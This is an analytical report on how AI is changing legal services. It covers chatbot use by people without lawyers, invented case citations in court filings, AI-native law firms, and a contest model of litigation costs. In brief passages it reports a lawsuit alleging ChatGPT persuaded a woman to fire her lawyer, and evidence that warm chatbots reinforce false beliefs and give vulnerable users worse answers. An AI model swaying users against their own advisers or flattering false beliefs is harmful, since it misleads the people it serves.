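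British respondents mostly asked chatbots about everyday problems, such as faulty goods, refunds, deposits, evictions, rent, neighbours, dismissal and discrimination. Legal aid covers few of these. Of the 233 users, 77 shared their conversations, and JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) includes some of the messages. One person's landlord was claiming the whole deposit. Another had just received a text from a bailiff and wanted a script to read on the phone. Many asked for legal information and drafting help, and some wanted comfort because they were afraid of court or of losing a job.

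Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, studied what people type rather than what they remember or choose to share. They used an OpenAI model to label 2,122 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with ChatGPT. Of the labeled conversations, 1,367 had some legal content, and 972 asked for guidance that was practical or specific to the person.

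| Main request | Share of the 1,367 legal conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on the person's own rights and options | 52.1% | Whether a landlord may evict them |
| Information or explanation | 21.4% | How civil and criminal law differ |
| Steps, forms and deadlines | 13.2% | How to file an appeal |
| Drafting a document | 10.0% | A termination clause |
| Other | 1.9% | A quiz about contract law |
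| Reviewing a document | 1.4% | What a clause means |

The sample shows that people mostly want advice about their own situation, the kind of help that UPL rules reserve for lawyers. It can't show how common legal questions are, because the researchers deliberately included many legal conversations. Immigration was the largest topic, at 14% of the conversations that sought guidance. Criminal law, intellectual property, business and tax followed at about 11% each, ahead of housing at 8% and family matters and estates at 5%. This ranking is very different from the British list. WildChat's users came to a free chatbot on a website popular with software developers, which may be why intellectual property ranks above housing.

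People turn to chatbots at every stage of a dispute. Some of the British respondents wanted to know their rights before complaining to anyone, and others were preparing for a hearing. In WildChat, 69% of the people who wanted guidance asked for it in their first message, and the rest asked later. In Australia, Dane Cowley of the legal technology company LawConnect thinks that people now analyse their problem and draft documents before they see a lawyer (Taylor, 2026, *Lawyers warned*). The article has no figures to support this, but his view fits the British conversations.

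The British survey weakens the claim that people who use a chatbot would otherwise have no help. Only 6% of chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. On average they used 3.7 sources of help, including friends, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Of the chatbot users, 33.9% had also consulted a solicitor, compared with 44.6% of people who hadn't used a chatbot. That leaves roughly 154 people who used a chatbot and no solicitor, or 11% of everyone with a dispute. The argument is about this group, and most of them had other help.

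The gap between 33.9% and 44.6% could mean that chatbots replace some visits to solicitors, but it could equally reflect who uses chatbots, since users were younger and more often male and employed. JUSTICE concludes that women, older people and the unemployed are benefiting less, and that the justice gap may be widening for them. If so, chatbots are first helping people who were already fairly good at finding help.

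### Clients who check their lawyers

Some chatbot users already have a lawyer and want to know whether the lawyer is doing a good job. One respondent to the British survey was unimpressed to discover that the solicitor handling a property purchase had checked a building's height on Google Maps. *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) describes another user who asked whether a conveyancer (a lawyer who handles property sales) could properly request the mortgage money without the client's consent. A third pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

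A chatbot's second opinion matters because legal work is a credence good, meaning clients can't easily judge its quality. They can't easily judge the chatbot's opinion of their lawyer either, but if the two disagree, the client has a specific question to ask. A solicitor who must explain why Google Maps was good enough is under more pressure than one whom nobody questions. A second opinion from another lawyer could cost hundreds of dollars, so few people with small matters would have sought one.

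Clients' use of chatbots may not lower their legal fees. Neilson (2026), in *Firms can cash in on clients’ AI itch*, cites Vivienne Chan, who runs Parachute, a company that supplies AI to law firms. Chan says clients who have done some of the work with a chatbot now expect a smaller bill or a quicker result. But according to Chan, lawyers won't rely on what these clients bring them, because they don't know where it came from or whether anyone has checked it, so the work takes as long as before and both sides are annoyed. Chan has a product to sell as the solution, but the account is believable.

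Lawyers have reason to be careful with AI-generated material from clients. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who had been disbarred, gave his lawyer three nonexistent cases from Google's Bard chatbot, and the lawyer put them in a court filing. According to researcher Damien Charlotin's database, Cohen had thought Bard was a kind of search engine. The judge didn't punish Cohen, reasoning that the licensed lawyer should have checked the cases.

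A client can also trust a chatbot over their lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that an insurer has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement. OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the case, and the outcome will depend on how rules against the unauthorized practice of law apply to software.

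### A debt claim from the envelope to the court

A debt buyer is suing the woman in New York from the earlier example over a credit card she had forgotten. She types what the papers say into an AI tool and asks what they mean.

A chatbot helps most at this point. Most defendants in such cases never respond, so an answer that gets her to respond could help her more than any answer she gets later, even if the explanation is imperfect. It may also calm her down, which would help if fear is keeping her from opening the envelope.

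Her defences depend on when she last paid, how the papers reached her and whether she has already settled the debt with somebody else. A lawyer would ask about all of these, but a chatbot may not. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had four lawyers read chatbots' answers about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. One of the lawyers' main complaints was that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts. In another of the study's examples, someone who shouted "I resign" at their manager and walked out wants to know whether they still have a job. GPT-5.5 Pro began by assuming that the person was in California. The researchers work in Berkeley, so this may have been a sensible guess, but it was still a guess about which state's law applies.

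New York gives a creditor three years to sue over consumer credit, and many other states give longer. If the chatbot wrongly assumes a longer limit, the woman in New York may never learn that the debt buyer sued too late. She is unlikely to correct it, because she doesn't know that the date matters. Conversations also tend to be too short for much questioning. In WildChat, the median person seeking legal guidance sent two messages.

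Next she fills in the form. The chatbot can explain "laches" as well as a lawyer could, and explaining a word carries little risk. Choosing the right boxes is harder because it depends on facts the chatbot may not have asked about. If she also asks for a polite paragraph to attach explaining herself, the draft might say that she lost her job and fell behind, which admits that she owes the money. The paragraph would read well, and she would have no reason to suspect it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up.

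To file the form, she has to get it to the court, send a copy to the debt buyer's lawyer and keep proof of both. A chatbot can list these steps, and in 13% of the legal conversations in WildChat, users mainly wanted help of this kind. But if she misunderstands and writes only to the debt buyer, she can still lose by default, and nobody will call to tell her about the mistake. A legal-aid worker at the courthouse would catch it quickly.

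Suppose she gets this far and the debt buyer asks the judge to rule without a trial. Now she has to write a legal argument that cites earlier cases. A similar task went wrong in *N.E.W. Credit Union v. Mehlhorn*, a 2024 Wisconsin appeal in Charlotin's database. Mehlhorn, who had no lawyer, cited cases that didn't exist. When the credit union pointed this out, she replied with eight new ones, and the court couldn't find four of those either. The judges admonished her and noted that they could have dismissed the appeal, but still considered her arguments as best they could.

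A free tool would have caught the invented cases. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, and its Citation Lookup page shows whether a citation leads to a real case. It can't show whether that case supports the argument, so she would have to read the case herself to find out.

### Whether people can judge the answers

A person without a lawyer has to decide alone whether to believe the chatbot. Schneiders and colleagues, in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), tested how people make that decision. They wrote 18 legal questions about traffic, planning and property law, and collected answers to each from ChatGPT-4o and British lawyers. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how willing they would be to act on each answer. Only some knew which answers came from the chatbot.

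Those who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the chatbot's advice. In a later experiment, people asked to tell the two kinds of answer apart did better than chance. People may prefer the chatbot's advice because they like the way chatbots write, since the preference doesn't seem to come from being unable to see a difference.

The experiment measured participants' willingness to act on advice, which could be good or bad. The researchers had also prepared complete questions for them, so the experiment didn't test the step where the woman in New York ran into trouble. The result is encouraging for chatbots because bottom-up adoption depends on people using the advice, but it is also worrying because people's confidence in the advice doesn't show that it is right.

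Lay users also struggle to verify legal information, and they often don't look for outside confirmation or simply ask a second chatbot, according to earlier research that Escher and colleagues review. A friendly manner may make this worse, since JUSTICE points to evidence that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs. JUSTICE also points to evidence that the people who sound most vulnerable get the least accurate answers, and several of the British respondents sounded very vulnerable.

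Chatbots have become more likely to give legal advice. Escher and colleagues built a test from 65 court cases in which judges had found that someone practised law without a licence, in fields such as immigration, bankruptcy and family law. For each case, they wrote a first-person message describing the victim's situation, followed by requests for the kind of help the court had forbidden. They sent these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Of nearly 27,000 responses, 58.4% did work that courts reserve for lawyers. Newer models did so more often and were less likely to suggest seeing a lawyer.

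The study connects this to the companies' policies. In its published 2023 principles, Anthropic told its models to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. The 2026 version compares the model to a friend who has a lawyer's knowledge and speaks frankly. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5, from 2026, but Haiku is also the smaller model, so the policy may not explain the whole difference. People without lawyers don't need permission from a firm or bar association to use AI, but they do depend on a few AI companies continuing to allow legal advice.

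The four lawyers reviewed 120 responses and found many that were incomplete, misleading or dangerous. In immigration matters, some answers muddled people's options in ways that could bring them to the attention of deportation officials. Some chatbots also asked for sensitive details they didn't need. The law protects what a client tells a lawyer, but that protection doesn't cover what people tell a chatbot. In a law firm's marketing poll published by Stacker, 45% of Americans said they would be comfortable sharing sensitive personal details with a chatbot to get legal help. The lawyers' sample was small, at ten conversations each, and it doesn't show how often bad advice causes harm, but users would struggle to notice these faults.

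### Invented cases in court

Invented cases are the AI failure that courts see most clearly. Charlotin, who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, records decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that someone had relied on material made up by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a total of 2,334 cases from dozens of countries in late November 2026. A separate UK tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases a month earlier, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

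Most of the people who get caught have no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October and found 885 involving self-represented people (59%) and 587 involving lawyers (39%). Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, found that self-represented people accounted for about 60% of American cases in both 2025 (308 of 524) and 2026 up to late July (405 of 668).

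The database's entries seem fairly accurate. The researcher Riana Pfefferkorn reviewed 117 entries for American lawyers and removed only three, two that involved self-represented people and one duplicate (Stanford CIS, 2025). But not every entry involves a punishment, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings had no errors or had errors that went unnoticed. The counts therefore can't show how often chatbots invent cases, or whether a self-represented person is more likely than a lawyer to file a made-up case.

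The error rates of AI tools for lawyers are also a problem for the established firms' case, which rests on having a professional check the work. Specialist research tools sold to lawyers gave false answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), though newer versions may well do better.

Invented citations now seem to be getting rarer. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he told Robert that better models and tools were the main reason. He doesn't think hallucinations are a major problem. The decline is probably a little smaller than it looks, because he keeps finding older decisions. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and late November, but only 117 of the decisions dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were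 older.

The advice could still be unsound even if it cited fewer fake cases. Hicks lists errors that are harder to spot, such as citing a real case for a point it doesn't support, relying on a decision that a higher court has overturned, or dropping a strong argument. Opponents and judges can look up a citation in seconds, but they have no reason to point out that a tenant forgot her best defence, so that kind of mistake never enters the database.

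Courts have mostly been lenient with people who have no lawyer. New York state judges were not imposing big fines on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). When the insurer sued OpenAI, Charlotin's database listed only 24 self-represented Americans fined for litigating with AI, although more than half of those fines were recent. In one of the newer cases, a federal magistrate judge fined a former wrestling coach $500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. Losing a case because the argument had no support may be harder to bear than a warning or a small fine.

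### Compared with no help

People who favour chatbots reply that these failures should be judged against the help people could otherwise get. For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer, a chatbot that is right most of the time may be the best help available. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Pfefferkorn agrees that most people can't afford a lawyer and finds it no wonder that they turn to cheap AI, but she calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by these tools.

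The reply is strongest in cases that people lose if they do nothing. Even a mediocre answer to the court probably improves the chances of the woman in New York. The same goes for a tenant who has received an eviction claim, or a worker with a few weeks left to complain about a dismissal.

The argument is much weaker where doing nothing is fairly safe. An immigrant without legal status who files a hopeless application may draw the attention of the officials he most needs to avoid. Someone who has already settled a claim can lose money by reopening it. In these situations bad advice can be worse than none, and a chatbot designed to be helpful will tend to suggest doing something. How much good or harm chatbots do therefore depends on the kind of problem people bring to them, and in WildChat the most common was immigration.

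For some people, the alternative to using AI themselves is bad help rather than no help. In *Kruse v. Karlen*, an American appeal in Charlotin's database, Karlen represented himself but hired a cheap online consultant to write his papers. The consultant used AI, at least 22 of the 24 cases in the brief were fabricated, and the court ordered Karlen to pay $10,000. A current chatbot and a free citation checker would very likely have served him better than the consultant did.

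Without a chatbot, most of the British users would realistically have turned to friends, a search engine, a government website or Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice. A chatbot is probably at least as good as an hour of searching forums, but good free advice from a person who knows the local court may well be better. The British researchers plan to interview their respondents about whether they acted on the chatbot's answers and how the dispute ended. Escher and colleagues think it is still unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than no help at all. Settling that would take a trial that gives a chatbot to some people with a live dispute, leaves others to find help as they normally would, and compares what happens to their deposits, debts and jobs.

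## The case that new law firms and corporate legal departments will lead

Some investors, in-house lawyers and scholars think neither established law firms nor people without lawyers will change the market much. A firm has little reason to cut its bill when AI saves an associate's time, and a tenant using a chatbot has nobody to check the answer. They expect the lead to come from new firms that rely on AI from the start, or from the companies that pay for most legal work and could now do more of it themselves.

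Their case starts with law firm partners, who bill for the hours that AI would remove and usually share out each year's profit instead of investing it. When the founders of Crosby, a New York firm that reviews contracts with AI, raised $60 million in 2026, they complained that America's 100 largest firms had made $69 billion in profit in a year and paid all of it to their partners, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby on Big Law R&D, Legora 100, TR + HotShot, Legal Innovators* (2026). This is a little unfair, since part of that profit is the partners' pay for their own legal work. Some large firms have also started to invest. Besides Kirkland's $500 million, A&O Shearman has announced $1.1 billion over five years, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle The Warm Body of Weil Gotshal* (2026).

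Julien Bek of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, whom Roberts and Wilkins quote, distinguishes AI companies that sell a tool from those that sell the finished work. Harvey sells a tool to lawyers, who still bill their clients for the work, while an AI-native firm sells the client a reviewed contract. Manifest OS, which builds AI-native firms and raised $60 million at a $750 million valuation, refuses to sell its software to existing firms because, its chief executive Dan Mishin says, they are "often beholden to billing customers more hours".

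### From the client's email to the bill

Norm Law is an AI-native firm that acts as outside counsel, mainly for financial companies. Its chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, used to run the executive committee of Sidley Austin, one of the largest American firms. In *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm*, Wooff (2026) reports Schmidtberger's account of how the work flows. The client's legal department emails an assignment, which goes directly to an AI agent that produces the first version. A senior associate reviews and improves it, then sends it to the client or the other side of the negotiation. A partner takes responsibility for the whole deal, and the client pays a price per deal, however long the work took.

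In a traditional firm, junior associates would write much of that first version, and the client would pay for their hours. Norm Law keeps some associates because Schmidtberger thinks partners' time is too valuable for routine checking. Pierson Ferdinand, which opened in 2024 with 130 lawyers, employs no associates, and its partners use AI for first drafts and summaries. But most of its clients still pay by the hour, at lower rates than a large firm charges, so a firm can use AI in place of junior associates without changing how it bills.

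Covenant works for investors in private funds. A client sends in a fund's agreement, and the software answers about 150 questions about it in a fixed structure. AI models check the answers, and when they flag a problem, a lawyer opens the document and makes a judgement. The client pays a fixed fee for this review, about 90% below the traditional rate. It can then negotiate alone or hire Covenant's lawyers by the hour for work the software doesn't do. Covenant has not published how often the software misses a clause that its lawyers then never see.

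Crosby charges per document. Its software and lawyers revise and negotiate commercial contracts that clients send by email, through Slack or from their contract-management systems. By late 2025 its median turnaround was 58 minutes, according to Upstarts Media's *This AI Law Firm Helps Startups Like Cursor Sell Faster*. Speed matters to its start-up clients because they often can't book a sale until both sides have signed.

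Garfield, a law firm in England, comes closest to being software. Someone with an unpaid invoice uploads it, and the platform drafts a polite reminder, then a formal demand and, if necessary, the court claim. The user never has to speak to a lawyer. According to Thomas (2026) in *Future of law*, the firm limits invented law by having the language model work within a system of fixed rules that controls the overall process. The user approves each document, and a lawyer checks the ones the language model wrote.

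Garfield Law's prices start at £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access*. (The SRA is the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England and Wales.) Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares "£7k in 5 minutes" debt recovery* reports that a transport consultancy recovered about £7,000 for £7.50 in fees. But the consultancy only had to send a letter, and a case takes much more work if the debtor contests it.

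In 2026 Garfield won a contested case for Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human-resources consultant who claimed £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court in London. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* lists the platform's work, which included the first demand, the reply to the counterclaim, four witness statements and the trial bundle. A human barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case, which depended on the terms of an oral agreement. The win is good evidence that AI can prepare a small claim, but it doesn't show how Taquidir would have done at the hearing without a barrister.

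| Firm | Work | How it charges | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant | Fund agreements, for investors | Fixed fee for review, hourly for the rest | 6 lawyers, $4 million raised |
| Crosby | Commercial contracts | Per document | Over 50 lawyers, about $86 million raised |
| Norm Law | Deals and advice, mainly for financial companies | Per deal | Over $260 million raised by its affiliate, Norm Ai |
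| Garfield | Debts up to £10,000 in England | Flat fees from £2 | Over 600 claims started |

### Why the work can be cheaper

Roberts and Wilkins argue that the new firms' advantage grows with size, because a firm that doubles its caseload must roughly double its staff, while its technology spending rises much more slowly. Model costs are small, as the results on Harvey's benchmark showed.

The checking still grows with the caseload. Crosby needs more than 50 lawyers, according to 董's *百年律所Weil Gotshal轰然倒塌，AI初创公司Crosby递交收购意向书*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Garfield's 600 claims in just over a year come to about eleven a week, few enough for one person to check, so its experience doesn't show what checking would cost at scale. Its co-founder, Philip Young, says lawyers rarely need to change anything and that the human check may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".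 That is plausible for demands and forms that follow fixed rules, but not for a merger, where the best agents still miss something in most assignments.

Simon Leaf, co-founder of Three Points Law, told Wooff that one of his lawyers with AI can handle matters that would take three or four at a big firm. That would cut lawyers' time by two-thirds to three-quarters, less than Covenant's 90%. Covenant saves more partly because it asks the same questions of the same kind of document every time. Young companies with venture capital sometimes sell below cost to win customers. None of these firms publishes its profits, so outsiders can't tell how much of the low price comes from efficiency and how much from investors' money.

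### Outside money and Carta's law firm

In July 2026 Norm Ai raised $120 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion. Its investors include Blackstone, Vanguard, the law firm Fenwick and a former chairman of Kirkland (Norm Ai, 2026). American rules generally stop such investors from owning a law firm, so they own part of Norm Ai, a software company. Norm Law, a separate partnership, uses Norm Ai's agents to serve clients. Cooley, another established firm, invested in Crosby in 2025 (Artificial Lawyer, *Hybrid AI Law Firm, Crosby, Raises $20m*, 2025). Some established firms evidently think the new firms could succeed and want a share of the profit if they do.

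England lets outside companies own law firms. In May 2026 Carta, an American software company that keeps records of who owns shares in start-ups and private funds, bought Avantia, an AI-native firm that the SRA regulates, and renamed it Carta Law. Avantia had served more than 200 asset managers since 2019, including 30% of the world's largest funds, according to The Next Web's *Carta acquires a law firm and bets the future of private capital*. Those clients manage $15 trillion, but that figure doesn't measure how much legal work they gave Avantia.

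Ward (2026), Carta's chief executive, explains the purchase in *Introducing Carta Law (fka Avantia Law)*, arguing that private equity and venture capital firms overpay top law firms for plentiful, uncomplicated work. Carta already keeps these clients' records, so it can offer the legal work inside software they use every day, whereas Covenant and Crosby had to win their clients from scratch. Roberts and Wilkins expect Carta to move from routine work towards more valuable advice, though it hasn't yet shown that clients would trust it with a disputed takeover.

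Private equity firms may also change demand directly, because each can choose lawyers for the many companies it owns. Roberts and Wilkins point out that Blackstone hires large law firms, invests in Norm Ai and co-founded a joint venture with Anthropic that installs AI in other businesses. Established law firms may want outside capital too. In April 2026 Wilkins brought together 50 managing partners, general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) and potential investors. Most agreed that the cost of AI and talent would push some firms to accept outside capital, but the investors worried about how AI would affect those firms' profits.

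England has allowed outside ownership of law firms for more than a decade, but outside investment alone has not displaced its leading firms. Supporters of the new firms have to argue that AI provides a much cheaper way to do legal work, which earlier investors lacked.

### Companies that keep the work

A company doesn't need a new law firm if its own lawyers can do the job. Harbor, a consultancy that advises legal departments, found in 2025 that 65% of them had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years. The share that expected to spend more on outside lawyers fell from 58% to 37%. Roberts and Wilkins, who report these results, add that in-house use of generative AI rose from 23% to 52% in one year, and that 64% of departments expect to rely less on outside firms because of AI.

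The 65% is a share of departments, so one that stopped sending out a single kind of contract counts the same as one that halved its outside spending. Companies have also been bringing legal work in-house since the 1990s, when General Electric built a large legal team to cut its bills. Before generative AI, Tracey Yurko of the hedge fund Bridgewater sorted the fund's legal work by complexity, gave some of it to the accounting firm PwC and cut costs by more than half. Yet companies overall kept spending about 60% of their legal budgets outside, mostly at established firms. The surveys show that companies want to keep more work in-house, but they wanted that before too, and the split between inside and outside spending hardly changed.

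Data from law firms offer a better test, because work that stays in-house should not appear in them. Demand at the Am Law 100 grew by less than 2% in late 2025, while demand at midsize firms grew by nearly 5%. Some clients were therefore probably moving work to cheaper firms, which are also incumbents. Profits per lawyer at the Am Law 100 have still risen by nearly 54% since 2019. Roberts and Wilkins's explanation is that the top firms are raising prices on work that clients dare not move, while losing the rest. That fits the figures, although demand at the top firms still grew, and its slow growth could also reflect a quiet market for deals.

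Keeping legal work in-house may also give a company the records that make AI useful. Eric Dodson Greenberg, the general counsel of Cox Media Group, argues that AI systems can capture how a company approached each contract and negotiation, including the reasoning, and that the client then keeps this knowledge. Law firms make the same argument about their own files. Whose records are more useful probably depends on how often the client does the same kind of work. A private equity firm that buys a company every month has plenty of its own examples, but a manufacturer that buys one competitor in ten years has almost none, while its law firm may have handled dozens of similar deals.

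In-house AI also affects who controls the legal budget. Legal departments have long resisted ordinary purchasing rules by arguing that only lawyers can judge lawyers. Roberts and Wilkins expect data on past results to weaken that argument, and sales and compliance teams already use contract software without going through the lawyers. If Roberts and Wilkins are right, procurement staff may be the ones who decide to stop using a law firm.

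### The model makers sell to everyone

Until 2026, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly reached lawyers through other companies' products. That changed in about a month:

- On April 30 Microsoft released Legal Agent inside Word. It checks a contract's clauses against the company's playbook, a list of the terms it will accept, and marks up changes for the other side.
- On May 12 Anthropic launched Claude for Legal. It has about a dozen add-ons for different kinds of practice, from checking a company before a purchase to preparing to question witnesses, and more than twenty connections to software that lawyers already use.
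- On June 1 OpenAI set up a legal unit under Jason Boehmig, a former lawyer who co-founded the contract-software company Ironclad.

These products give an in-house lawyer a cheap way to do the first review of a contract without leaving Word. The company's law firm and that firm's new rivals can use them too. Freshfields and Crosby were both using Claude for Legal on the day it launched. Since everyone can buy the same tools, buyers will compete on what they add to them. Clients should benefit more than any kind of law firm, because they can compare a firm's quote with what their own staff can do with the same tool.

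Law firms will evidently still pay for a specialist product built on an AI model they could use directly. Harvey, which sells such a product, kept growing after the model makers entered the legal market. *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that the company passed $400 million in annual recurring revenue by September 2026 and raised money at a $15.5 billion valuation. Legal software companies had seemed likely to suffer first. Robin AI, which sold contract software, collapsed in late 2025 after failing to close a funding round, and Microsoft hired the engineers who went on to build Legal Agent. When Anthropic released its first legal add-ons earlier in 2026, software and professional-services companies lost about $285 billion in market value.

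### Whether "incumbent" still means anything

Roberts and Wilkins write that before AI, the market had established law firms, alternative providers that did routine work, the big accounting firms and corporate legal departments, each with a distinct role. Now each organisation has several roles. Cooley owns a stake in a firm that could replace it. Harvey sells to law firms and also runs shared workspaces where clients could learn to rely less on those firms. Carta, a software company in April, owned a law firm by May. On this view, the leading incumbents will copy the challengers, and the challengers will use the incumbents' money, partners and suppliers, so it is a mistake to look for a contest between the two groups.

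Their examples are real and undermine any forecast that one kind of company will lead. But a firm with mixed investments can still have a clear role in a transaction. When Crosby reviews a contract for a fixed fee, the client pays less and no associate bills for it, whoever owns Crosby's shares. Cooley's stake doesn't change how Cooley charges its own clients. The categories are still useful if they describe who does the work and how the client pays, the two facts that matter for judging whether legal help has become cheaper. The argument is also hard to disprove, because almost any result is consistent with the claim that anything might happen next.

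### How much work the new firms have won

Nobody has published the new firms' share of the market, but it must be tiny. If they took in $400 million a year between them, as much as Harvey, that would be about 0.09% of the $447 billion that American legal businesses received in 2025, and $400 million is probably too high. Norm Ai, Crosby, Manifest and Covenant have together raised around $410 million, less than Kirkland alone plans to spend on its AI.

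Partners at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, which had about 1,200 lawyers and more than $2 billion in annual revenue, voted to dissolve the firm on November 10, 2026. A string of departures caused the collapse, including that of a star merger lawyer who left for Cravath with a team in September. AI doesn't seem to have played a part. Weil's biggest earners went to three established firms, Cravath, Paul Weiss and Skadden, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firms Circle What Is Left of Weil Gotshal* (2026). Three AI-native firms, Crosby, Scissero and Vetta, pursued what remained. Crosby bid for the brand and some internal data, while Vetta wants the precedents and negotiating playbooks. Clients' rights to confidentiality may prevent a buyer from using much of this material.

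Weil's clients had mostly hired it for large mergers, bankruptcies and lawsuits, which Crosby and Covenant don't claim to handle, so its collapse is a poor test of who will win routine contract work. It does show that in the expensive half of the corporate market, clients still place their trust in individual partners, and those partners chose other old firms. Norm Law has drawn the same lesson and hired a well-known partner from Sidley as chairman, even though Schmidtberger says the firm wants to keep its knowledge in software.

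The new firms differ in whether they take work from incumbents. Carta Law openly seeks work that private equity firms now give to top law firms, and Norm Law seeks the same kind of client. Some of Covenant's work is probably new and some taken from incumbents. Fund investors have always needed to read the agreements, but Wooff notes that they can't always justify an associate's rates, and some may previously have signed after a quick look. Crosby's start-up clients might otherwise have used an outside firm, hired a first in-house lawyer or waited longer to close a sale.

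Garfield mostly serves people who went without legal help. Young says small businesses often didn't chase their debts because it cost too much, which is believable when the debt is a few hundred pounds. But the firm reports having recovered or resolved just over £500,000 for its users in just over a year, less than the annual profit of a single partner at many large firms. Garfield also sells to law firms. In Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, Young says these firms saw at once that the platform would let them take on more small claims without hiring. If many do, Garfield will have both increased the number of claims and strengthened established firms.

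Covenant, Crosby and Garfield are all still in business, but none opened before 2024, so it is too early to tell whether they will last. They have shown that a client can get some kinds of legal work quickly at a fixed price. Apart from Garfield and LawFairy, an immigration service that the SRA authorised in February 2026, the new providers mostly serve companies and investors, which could already afford a lawyer and now have a cheaper option.

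## The case that neither route will change much without changes to rules and courts

Curl and colleagues doubt that better AI will by itself make legal help cheaper, whoever adopts it. Curl is a law student at Harvard, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a sceptical book about AI. They think that even if AI did legal tasks very well, people would not get the results they want for less money unless courts, regulators and legislators changed how the legal system works.

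### How a saving gets lost

AI cuts the hours spent on each output, such as a motion or a contract, but clients pay for outcomes, such as a settled dispute or a signed deal. Curl and colleagues describe three bottlenecks that can keep that saving from reaching clients.

Regulation can prevent savings from AI if rules against the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) deter a charity from offering a legal tool, or if Rule 5.4 keeps out the investors who would pay for one. Adversarial escalation can use up the savings, because winning a lawsuit depends on doing better than the opponent. Both sides therefore have a reason to put the hours they save into more work, and firms that bill by the hour earn more when they do. The third bottleneck is the pace of human decision-makers. Even if AI made every document free, a judge would still have to read the filings, and a company would still have to understand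 the contract it was signing.

A state that abolished its UPL rules tomorrow would therefore remove only one obstacle, and longer lawsuits could still absorb what its residents saved.

### A lawsuit in which both sides file twice as much

Suppose a builder sues a customer for $160,000. Each side files ten motions, and each motion takes ten hours at $400 an hour, so each side spends $40,000. A side's chance of winning equals its share of all the motions filed, so each has a 50% chance. AI then halves the time a motion takes, which cuts its cost from $4,000 to $2,000.

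| | Builder's motions | Customer's motions | Builder's chance of winning | Builder's bill | Customer's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 50% | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| With AI, nobody files more | 10 | 10 | 50% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| With AI, only the builder files more | 20 | 10 | 67% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| With AI, both file more | 20 | 20 | 50% | $40,000 | $40,000 |

If neither side files more, each saves $20,000. But the builder can spend that $20,000 on ten more motions and raise its chance of winning by 17 percentage points, worth about $27,000. The customer can cancel that gain by doing the same. They end up with the odds and bills they started with, and the judge has 40 motions to read instead of 20.

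Economists call this model a Tullock contest. If the sum in dispute is V, a motion costs c, and the builder files x motions while the other side files y, the builder wants to maximise V·x/(x+y) − c·x. When both sides choose their best number of motions, each spends V/4, here $40,000, whatever a motion costs, so making motions cheaper only leads them to file more.

Real lawsuits are rarely this bad. Courts limit the length of filings, and a hopeless claim will fail however many motions support it. Clients can keep more of the savings when extra work has less effect on the result. That effect is hard to measure because nobody can rerun a lawsuit with fewer motions.

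The model also assumes that both sides are already contesting the case. Without help, the woman in New York whom a debt buyer is suing would probably file nothing and lose by default, as most defendants in such cases do. A first filing would improve her chances far more than another filing would improve the debt buyer's. The escalation argument therefore applies better to commercial lawsuits than to people who currently go without help.

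### What happened when documents went digital

Curl and colleagues draw their evidence of escalation from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other the documents that bear on the case. Each side pays to search its own documents, so an opponent can run up its costs by asking for too much. The side holding the documents can retaliate by handing over so many that the useful pages are hard to find. In one case, a party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper that the other side's lawyers could barely read and that made them feel sick.

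Digital files made searching faster, which might have cut these costs, but there was also far more to search. Federal rules limit discovery to what is proportional to the case, so when each document becomes cheaper to review, a judge may let lawyers demand more documents.

The cost figures fit this account. Average litigation costs at Fortune 200 companies rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, counting only cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees. Discovery accounts for a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that involve it. One trade association estimated that lawyers produce more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial.

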